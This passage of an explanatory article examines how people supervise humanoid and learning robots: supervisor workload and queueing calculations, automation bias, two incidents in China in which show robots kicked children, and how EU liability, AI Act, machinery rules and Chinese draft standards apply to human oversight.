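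Wang and colleagues stored the takeovers with the robots' own attempts and trained on both, judging each by whether the task succeeded. HiL-SERL, an earlier system from the University of California, Berkeley, also combines human feedback with the robot's own trials. According to Tech Briefs, it learned within one to two hours to assemble a computer motherboard. Learning from results makes the robot less dependent on the quality of each takeover, because a correction that leads to failure is treated as a failure.

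Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, use human takeovers only in the first stage. Operators demonstrate each task and correct the robots until the shared model works reasonably well, and then up to 96 robots practise by themselves. When an attempt fails, the software takes up to three seconds of the recording from shortly before the end and searches successful attempts, from any robot, for similar moments. The model then trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments. On packing a phone into its box, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. Across five tasks, the final models succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of 120 trials, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

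People still had to reset the objects after each attempt and record whether it had succeeded. An operator who takes over can correct one dangerous movement in an otherwise good attempt, whereas an operator who marks the whole attempt as a success may be approving that movement for the other 95 robots. The researchers wrote detailed rules to prevent some of this. In the flower-arranging task, for example, moving the vase by more than two centimetres counted as a failure. The rules could cover only problems the researchers had thought of, but an operator who takes over can also respond to problems nobody expected.

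The 96 robots had a technical fault, such as a computer running out of memory, about once every 22 minutes across the fleet. This rate does not measure how often a person would have taken over. Faulty robots were out of action for 1.3% of the total robot time, while the others kept working.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

The standard measure is fan-out, which the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed in 2003. It is the number of robots that one person can keep working at once:

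fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If each robot works for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can supervise 21 robots, a number called the fan-out. The supervisor helps each robot in turn while the other 20 work, and finishes the round just as the first needs help again.

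This assumes that the robots take turns. In practice two may need help at once, and a queue forms. Suppose a supervisor has ten robots, each of which needs a minute of help every 20 minutes on average, at random times. That makes half a request a minute, so the supervisor is busy half the time. If the length of the help also varies randomly around one minute, the average wait is

*W* = *ρ* · *s* / (1 − *ρ*) = 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 = 1 minute

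where *ρ* is the share of the time the supervisor is busy and *s* is the average time a request takes. About one request in nine waits for more than three minutes. So even with less than half the robots that the fan-out formula allows, the average request waits as long as it takes to deal with.

This simple queue slightly overstates the wait, because a robot that is already waiting can't send another request. The next table corrects for that and includes cases in which the supervisor needs an extra half minute to work out what the robot was doing.

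| Robots | Time per request | Supervisor busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 min | 46% | 40 s |
| 10 | 1.5 min | 65% | 1 min 40 s |
| 21 | 1 min | 87% | 3 min 10 s |
| 21 | 1.5 min | 99% | 10 min 25 s |

With 21 robots, three or four are out of action on average even if each request takes only a minute. The extra half minute, which is a realistic allowance, more than triples the wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) added waiting times to a simulation of one person in charge of several drones. This cut the number of drones the person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because of the time they needed to understand the situation. Even with highly automated drones that called for help only in exceptional cases, the number fell by 36%.

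Better robots may also raise fan-out less than their owners expect. Training on takeovers probably removes the common, easy failures first. If a robot learns to work for 40 minutes between takeovers instead of 20, but the remaining problems take three minutes each to solve instead of one, fan-out drops from 21 to about 14.

A 40-second wait hardly matters when a robot is standing in front of a jammed box, but a humanoid that loses its balance falls in little more than a second. With only two robots, the chance that the supervisor is busy with the other one at that moment is about one in 21, and even a free supervisor would usually be too late. The Sirius operator needed two seconds to react while watching a single arm and doing nothing else. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019), a review of 129 studies, found that people already sitting at the controls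 of an automated car took 2.7 seconds on average to take over.

### What happens to the supervisor's attention and skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, which is usually the hardest part. Operators have to watch a process in which almost nothing happens, which people do badly after about half an hour. Operators also lose the skill of running the process by hand because they no longer practise it, yet they have to take over when it behaves abnormally and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

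Her argument applies especially well to robots that learn from takeovers, because each successful round of training leaves the operator with fewer chances to practice. Experiments on other kinds of automation support both parts of her argument.

The most recent evidence on skill comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without the AI during the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In examinations without it during the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part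 of the fall. But it suggests that people may get worse at spotting things unaided within months of an AI's introduction.

Pilots show a more mixed pattern. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hands-on flying was rusty but largely intact. They had more trouble with the mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. If this carries over to robots, a supervisor who hasn't taken over for weeks may still guide the robot's hand well but be slow to see what has gone wrong.

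Dell'Acqua (2022) studied attention in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters who assessed job applications with help from an AI. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with a weaker one. They spent less time on each application and more often accepted the AI's choice without checking it. The recruiters made decisions at their own pace, so their task was closer to approving a robot's plan than to watching it move.

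An older experiment comes closer to a supervisor's job. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer and manage fuel by hand in a flight simulation while an automatic system looked for engine faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed the same throughout, and about 82% when it alternated between good and poor every ten minutes. Constant reliability seems to have made people less watchful, even when that reliability was mediocre.

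However, when people only had to watch for faults, they detected them very well regardless of the system's reliability. The sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so the result doesn't contradict Bainbridge's point about long watches. It does suggest that the risk grows when a supervisor has other work, and a person supervising ten robots always has the other nine to attend to while checking one.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people noticed more automation failures after they had done the automated task by hand for ten minutes. To partly counter missed failures, a factory could schedule regular sessions in which supervisors control a robot by hand even though it doesn't need them. This would reduce output a little, but it would keep supervisors in practice and give the robot new training data, which it would otherwise stop getting once it hardly ever failed.

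### Exceptions for people, emergencies for machines

Robot makers can answer that nobody should expect a supervisor to stop a robot from falling. Automatic safety functions would handle anything that unfolds within seconds, and people would handle exceptions such as a torn label, a missing part or an unusual customer request. On this view, a minute's wait for the supervisor would reduce productivity but wouldn't affect anyone's safety.

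This is the right division for most of the work, and it gives the supervisor regular activity instead of a long watch. But it depends on the robot detecting its own problems. Liu and colleagues let the human decide when to take over, because they wanted every task to succeed and could not rely on the robot to detect its errors. A supervisor with 21 robots can't watch them all, so the person moves from being on the loop to being in it only when software alerts them that a robot needs help.

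When one person supervises several robots, unreported problems matter more than slow answers. Ten robots that each need help every 20 minutes should make 30 requests an hour. If the software misses 5% of the problems, the supervisor won't be told about 12 of them in an eight-hour shift. Most will be harmless, such as a part in the wrong bin. Some may not be, and the supervisor can't tell which, because the screen shows nothing unusual.

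Exceptions can also turn into emergencies. For example, a leaking bottle held by a robot that is standing still is an exception, but it becomes an emergency if the robot carries it past a heater. A safety function that detects only people would not react to the bottle, and a supervisor who is three minutes behind would respond too late.

Automatic responses can make matters worse, too. In October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision, and the taxi dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over, as it was designed to do after a crash. The movement took only a few seconds, so a remote assistant would have had little chance to prevent it. A person at the scene would have known not to move the car. This is an argument for giving people near a humanoid a way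 to stop it, however good its remote supervisors are, and for making the robot wait for a person before it moves again after hitting somebody.

### Staffing ratios

No maker of humanoids appears to have published how often people take over from its robots in a factory or warehouse, or how many robots each supervisor has. Figure comes closest in its November 2025 account of a trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina. The account lists interventions per shift as one of its main measures, with a target of zero, but doesn't give the number that occurred. The ROVE experiments used two people per robot, which is typical of a laboratory, where the purpose is to collect good data. 1X's plans for home robots assume one operator per robot during a session. Neither ratio shows how many people a warehouse would need to supervise its robots.

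Driverless taxis are the nearest comparison. A taxi that stops and waits for advice can block traffic but, unlike a humanoid, it won't fall over. Remote assistants for taxis also mostly answer questions, such as whether the car may cross a line to get round a parked lorry, and leave the driving to the car.

In late 2023, Cruise said that its cars received remote help 2% to 4% of the time and that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. By the fan-out formula, one person could have handled 25 to 50. Cruise kept the number of cars per assistant well below that limit, which makes sense because queues grow quickly near it. *The New York Times* reported at about the same time that Cruise employed 1.5 operations workers per car. That figure is compatible with Cruise's because it includes many workers who never assisted a moving car remotely. A buyer told that one person can run 20 humanoids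 also needs to know who will charge them, reset them and pick them up when they fall.

Waymo, Cruise's larger rival, told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. Waymo reached that ratio after more than a decade of improving its software and many millions of miles of driving without anyone at the wheel. A humanoid maker that promises a similar ratio should be able to show how often its robots ask for help, how long they wait for it, and how often they need it but don't ask.

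## A child kicked by a humanoid, and the law on human oversight

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid performing a martial-arts routine kicked a small boy in the abdomen at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region. At robot shows, the operator is often a few metres from a single robot, holding a remote control, whereas a supervisor who looks after 20 warehouse robots may take minutes to reach the one that needs help.

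The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, which collects five press reports, identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 but does not establish what caused the kick. The G1 is about 1.3 metres tall and weighs about 35 kg. According to Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, the boy was of kindergarten age and leaned in close while the robot was doing a spinning kick. China Newsweek's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) adds that the venue had no solid barriers and that many children were watching at close range. The boy's mother said he was not seriously hurt. According to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), his parents went to the police, and the venue drew criticism for not apologising.

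There is little evidence about who was controlling the robot. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports the parents' complaint that staff were operating the robot and it was not autonomous. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* treats the kick as harm by an autonomous robot. Both descriptions could be partly right. Lim says robots at such shows perform programmed moves, and robotics researchers writing for AlterNet say users control the H1, a larger Unitree humanoid, with a handheld joystick. If the Urumqi show worked this way, an employee pressed a button to start the kick and the robot's software carried it out.

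Nobody has published the robot's control records or the outcome of the parents' report to the police. It is therefore unknown whether one press started a single kick or a whole routine, whether the robot's sensors played any part, and whether anyone tried to stop it.

### What could have stopped the kick

Suppose the robot's foot swings through a half-circle with a radius of 0.6 metres at 4 m/s. It travels 1.9 metres in 0.47 seconds. If a child leans in when the foot is halfway round, 0.24 seconds remain. A person needs about that long just to react, and the radio link and the leg's braking take more time. The speed and radius are assumptions, but the kick would have to last several times as long for a person to interrupt it reliably. Cutting the power would not have helped much either, because the robot was standing on one leg beside a crowd of children and could have fallen on them.

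Lim puts the G1's kicking force at about 100 newtons and compares it to the impact of a 10 kg object. That is only the weight of such an object at rest. If 2 kg of leg moving at 4 m/s comes to a halt over 5 centimetres, the average force is

*F* = *mv*²/(2*d*) = 2 × 4²/(2 × 0.05) = 320 newtons

so the published figure may make the kick sound gentler than it could be. It does not explain how anyone measured the force.

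The operator's best chance to prevent the injury was before the kick began, when looking around for another five seconds would have done no harm. That check only works if people then stay where they are. If a single press starts a 30-second routine, the operator may have checked the crowd half a minute before the dangerous move.

A barrier would have protected the boy even if the operator hadn't reacted. If the robot can take two steps of 0.3 metres before it kicks, its foot reaches 1.2 metres from where the robot started. If it falls over after those steps, its head reaches 1.9 metres. With another half-metre for children who lean over the rope, the crowd should stand about 2.5 metres away.

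In *When a Robot Kicks a Child*, an article on a blog of the Belgian university KU Leuven, Nisevic and Ge (2026) argue that the public debate about who should pay begins too late. They would first ask why the robot was able to hurt a child, including whether it perceived its surroundings adequately and whether anyone was "meaningfully in control". They add that a fault in one module of a robot can spread to modules built by other companies. This is a problem with robots run by learned models, but a show robot can injure someone without any module failing. If the routine never used the cameras, the robot may have done exactly what its operator started.

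### A second kick, with a known operator

An earlier injury in Xiangyang, Hubei province, was worse, and in that case the venue has said who was controlling the robot. Ziniu News' *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026) gives the fullest account. On 12 November 2025, a kindergarten class visited the city's science museum and stood in a circle around a robot. According to the mother's description of the surveillance video, a staff member steered the robot closer. It took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun, and its foot hit the face of a five-year-old girl who was standing still. She lost four baby teeth, two of them later because of gum damage, and doctors stitched her lip.

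The museum says that the operator "did not anticipate the safe distance" and operated the robot wrongly. He worked full-time for Anda Chuangzhan, a Hefei company that ran the museum's exhibits under contract. The museum adds that the robot was still in training and rehearsal, not giving a scheduled public show. Even so, a ring of small children stood around it. Anda Chuangzhan later told China Newsweek that the robot was a Unitree product.

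The operator had the authority to start, modify and stop the robot, and was using that authority when he moved it towards the children and triggered the kick. His direct control did not protect the girl from his misjudgement of the distance, and she had no more time to get out of the way than she would have had with an autonomous robot.

The family says there was no barrier, no warning line and nobody assigned to watch the children. It asked repeatedly for the operator's qualifications, his training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report, but nine months later nobody had produced any of them. The logs would show which command the operator sent and when, so without them outsiders can't rule out that the robot also did something he hadn't asked for.

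Operators in this business may have little training. A manager at another amusement park, whom China Newsweek calls Huang Nan, said that anyone who can afford a robot can start putting on shows, because the remote control is easy to learn. His own park has four designated operators, posts a safety officer at every performance and clears the crowd before large movements. He called these precautions voluntary, since no common standard defines what operators must do to comply.

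### Who might be liable

Fa Liangrui, a lawyer, told Ziniu News that if the operator in the Xiangyang case made a mistake while doing his job, his employer is in principle responsible for the harm. She said the museum could share responsibility if its supervision or protection on site was inadequate, because hiring a contractor does not remove its duty to keep visitors safe. The kindergarten's responsibility, in her view, depends on how it organised and supervised the visit. By August 2026 the parties had not agreed on a settlement. The family wanted 150,000 yuan to settle everything, while the company offered medical costs plus 20,000 yuan that it called humanitarian aid.

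More parties could be responsible when a learned model chooses the movement. CLM, an American association for people who handle insurance claims, lists the hardware maker, the developer of the AI model, the integrator who assembled the system, and an owner who gave an ambiguous spoken command. The table below applies this list to a robot show in the EU.

| Party | Ground for a claim | Likely defence |
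|---|---|---|
| Maker | The robot can kick at full speed without checking for people | The manual told users to keep people away |
| Model developer | A defective component chose or shaped the movement | The model worked as specified and the maker used it wrongly |
| Integrator | It added a dangerous routine or removed a limit | The change was minor and the maker allowed it |
| Operator's employer | The operator was careless or untrained | The child moved unexpectedly |
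| Owner or venue | It put up no barrier, or gave an unsafe instruction | A contractor was in charge of safety |

Product liability covers the first three parties, while claims against the others usually depend on national rules about fault. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A humanoid sold before then stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone in 2028. The revised directive explicitly counts software as a product, whether it is installed in the robot or supplied through the cloud. Lawyers disputed whether the 1985 directive did. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

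A court judging whether a product is defective must consider how the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects its safety. It also considers foreseeable use, which for a show robot includes children leaning in. Makers are normally not liable for a defect that did not exist when they sold the product, but they lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that remained within their control. A company that retrains its home robots on data from human takeovers and sends them a new model every month therefore can't rely on the robot having been safe when it left the factory.

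Liability is less clear when a robot learns from its owner. Suppose an owner corrects the robot until it carries hot cups at shoulder height. The maker never sent an update, but it designed a robot that could learn to do this. The directive's preamble supports holding the maker liable, because it says that a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain responsible for harm from that behaviour.

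Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can become liable as a manufacturer. This could matter for robot shows, since science museums often buy Unitree robots for further development, according to China Newsweek. A contractor that added the spinning kick might be liable as a manufacturer. If the kick came with the robot, the contractor could argue that it only triggered a move the maker had supplied.

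The directive would also have helped with the missing logs, at least in a claim against the maker. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible. The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. The operator's mistake doesn't reduce what the maker owes the child, though the maker may try to recover some of the money from the operator's employer.

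### When the AI Act applies to a humanoid

The law firm SKW Schwarz notes that "humanoid robots" are not a separate legal category, so the legal duties depend on what a robot does and how people use it. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, and a humanoid's AI can count as high-risk in two ways.

One way AI can be high-risk is through product law. It must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or be such a product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. For machines, that assessment is compulsory when a system with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning performs a safety function. A learned person detector that triggers a protective stop would be a clear candidate. A learned model that controls how the robot fetches cups might not be, if a conventional laser scanner performs the safety function.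 The oversight rules could then exclude the part of the robot that decides where to walk and what to grasp.

The other way a robot can be high-risk is through its use, if that use is on a list of sensitive ones. A warehouse humanoid that also evaluated workers' performance could be high-risk for that reason, even if it moved safely.

Neither set of duties applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the political agreement behind that amendment, announced in May, the Act does not apply directly to machinery, and the Commission is to write matching requirements into machinery law. For many humanoids, Article 14 may therefore serve as a model for later machinery rules rather than bind the maker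 directly.

Article 14 would probably not have applied to the robot in Urumqi under any of these arrangements, because a programmed kick started by remote control involves no learned safety function and no listed use.

### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight. Its first paragraph requires the provider, usually the maker, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. On a humanoid, this requirement would apply to the screen, the remote control and any signals on the robot's body.

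Under the second paragraph, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. A maker therefore can't assume that spectators will always stay behind a rope.

Under the third, oversight has to match the risk, the robot's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build the measures into the robot, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or both. A factory robot might have a fenced area and a trained supervisor, while a robot for a shopping centre would need more protection built in.

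The fourth paragraph lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

**(a) Understand the system and monitor it.** They need to know its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong. For a humanoid this should include how far it can reach, how it falls and whether it can see behind itself. For dance routines, the most important thing an operator needs to know is that the robot ignores its cameras while performing them.

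**(b) Awareness of over-reliance.** The Act calls over-reliance "automation bias". A warning in the manual might satisfy a lenient reading of this requirement, but it may not keep people checking a robot that usually works. Practice with deliberately introduced faults would do more to keep them checking.

**(c) Interpret the output correctly.** A humanoid's output is largely movement, so an operator watching it raise a leg needs to know whether it is stepping, kicking or losing its balance. IHMC's transparent preview would help with this. The clause would be hard to meet with a planner that passes only lists of numbers to the motors.

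**(d) Decide not to use the system, or override it.** The clause also covers reversing an output. An operator can cancel a planned kick or steer the robot elsewhere, but can't reverse a kick that has landed.

**(e) Intervene or stop it.** The operator must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". A button that only cuts the power would probably not qualify on a two-legged robot, because the robot could fall.

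A fifth paragraph requires two people to verify certain biometric identifications, and most humanoids would not be affected.

Organisations that use high-risk systems have their own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If this had applied in Xiangyang, the museum's contractor would have needed the training records that the family could not obtain. The duty does not cover someone who uses a robot at home for private purposes, so a family with a humanoid depends almost entirely on what the maker has built in.

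### Machines that change their behaviour

The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It is more specific than the AI Act about moving machines. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. The machine must be correctable at all times so that it stays safe. The maker must set limits for safety functions in its risk assessment, and learning may not change the machine's settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard.

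Under these rules, a humanoid could learn a better way to hold a cup but could not learn to keep a shorter safety distance. But the Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so people could argue over whether the term covers a network that learned everything before sale and has not changed since.

Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the maker must keep the data for a year so that authorities can check compliance. The data might show that a humanoid detected a child and failed to stop, but not necessarily which button an operator pressed. This rule doesn't give a family an automatic right to the data.

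Where relevant, autonomous machines should also tell operators what they are going to do and why, in a way people can understand. For autonomous mobile machines, the Regulation describes a remote supervisor who receives information and warnings. The supervisor may start the machine, stop it or send it to a safe position, but only while able to see the area where it moves, directly or by camera. The machine must not operate unless this supervisory function is active. Beyond starting and stopping the machine, the supervisor has very little authority to change what it does. A company that wants its remote staff to guide a robot's hands would have to treat this as a separate form of control and show that it is safe too.

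Machines must normally have an emergency stop, except where it would not lessen the risk. A maker could argue that a humanoid qualifies for this exception because stopping it only makes it fall. That argument would be weak for a robot that can sit down before the power goes off, and it would be a poor reason to leave people nearby with no way to stop a robot walking towards them.

The Regulation also excludes equipment made specifically for fairgrounds and amusement parks, the kind of place where the boy was hurt. An ordinary G1 would probably still be covered, since buyers use it for many purposes, but a humanoid sold only for amusement-park shows might not be. National safety rules would then have to protect the spectators.

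### China's planned ethics standard

China's industry ministry, MIIT, proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids on 2 December 2026. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reports that robots would have to make clear, for as long as they are switched on, that they are robots. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact, and a one-touch control would turn off the robot's emotional mode. Each robot would carry a unique code that nobody can alter.

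The code would help trace responsibility. In Xiangyang, though, people already knew which robot had kicked the girl and who employed its operator. The family lacked a record of the commands. The identity rule has a similar limit. Bystanders learn from it that they are facing a robot, but not whether a person is steering it, which was the open question at Tesla's Miami event.

The switch would turn off simulated emotion, but published summaries mention no comparable control for movement. A robot could stop acting affectionate while its arms kept moving. Rules about stopping movement may appear in the eight companion standards listed by Stan (2026) in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, whose subjects include mechanical safety, data recording and management of the whole machine. Stan also reports that Unitree, UBTech and Agibot are helping to draft the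 ethics standard, so the maker of the robot in Xiangyang will have a say in it.

The standard does not bind anyone yet. In *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), MIIT invites comments from 3 to 9 December on whether to start nine standards projects. The ministry would still have to draft, consult on and adopt each text. Once a mandatory standard is in force, Chinese law forbids companies to make, sell or import products that do not meet it. The standard would therefore have more force than most international robot standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

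Another Chinese document, the ethical guidelines that the science ministry issued on 30 November, deals more directly with human control. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), the guidelines call for manual intervention and transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or terminate a robot's operations when necessary. This covers the authority to modify and to stop, but the guidelines concern research and development, and Xinhua mentions neither a time limit nor a penalty.

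Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) reports that six national standards taking effect on 1 April 2027 recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s when a humanoid approaches people and require it to compute its whole-body movement at least once every 20 milliseconds. At 0.5 m/s, a robot takes four seconds to reach a person two metres away, which gives the person useful time to react. But the recommended speed would not stop a robot that is standing still from kicking at 4 m/s. The fast computation helps the robot keep its balance but does not give its operator more time to think.

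### Complying with no time to act

An operator can stop a movement in time only if

*t*_available > *t*_notice + *t*_decide + *t*_stop

where *t*_available is the time between the first sign of danger and the harm, and the other terms are the times the person needs to notice and decide and the robot needs to stop. For a robot walking at 0.5 m/s towards someone two metres away, the available time is four seconds. If noticing and deciding take one second and the stop takes 1.5, the operator succeeds. For the kick, with 0.24 seconds available, the operator fails even if the robot can stop instantly.

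Suppose a maker sells a kicking humanoid whose AI is high-risk. The maker supplies a clear manual, trains operators to guard against over-reliance and shows the next move on the remote. The operator can cancel any move before it starts, and a stop button brings the robot safely to a standing position within half a second. On a literal reading, the robot meets every item in Article 14's list, (a) to (e), but the operator still can't keep it from hitting a child who leans in during a kick.

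The maker should not be able to rely on that reading. Article 14 requires effective oversight that is proportionate to the risk, and a stop that always comes too late is not effective against this danger. Article 9 also requires providers to reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, before they rely on warnings and training. But neither article sets a minimum time for a person to act, so an inspector and a maker could reasonably disagree about how much time is enough.

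| Text | Could the kicking robot comply? | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | On a literal reading of the list, yes | Oversight has to be effective and match the risk |
| Machinery Regulation | Not without protection against contact, if it applies | The fairground exclusion might remove the robot from its scope |
| China's planned ethics standard | Yes, judging by the published summaries | The companion standards may add rules on movement |
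| China's research guidelines | Yes, if a person can interrupt the robot | Intervention should be possible "when necessary" |
| China's speed recommendation | Yes, if the robot kicks while standing | The recommendation concerns walking near people |

The Machinery Regulation does better because it doesn't rely on the operator alone. Makers have to prevent dangerous contact with moving parts, by design or with guards and protective devices. For example, a sensor could watch a line 2.5 metres from the robot and block the next kick whenever someone crosses it. A child running at 3 m/s would come within reach of the foot 0.63 seconds after crossing the line, and a swing that has already begun ends within 0.47 seconds. That leaves only 0.16 seconds for the sensor to react and the robot to lower its foot, so a careful designer would move the line back another metre. The operator would still decide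 when the show starts, and would have to check that the area is clear before allowing the robot to kick again.
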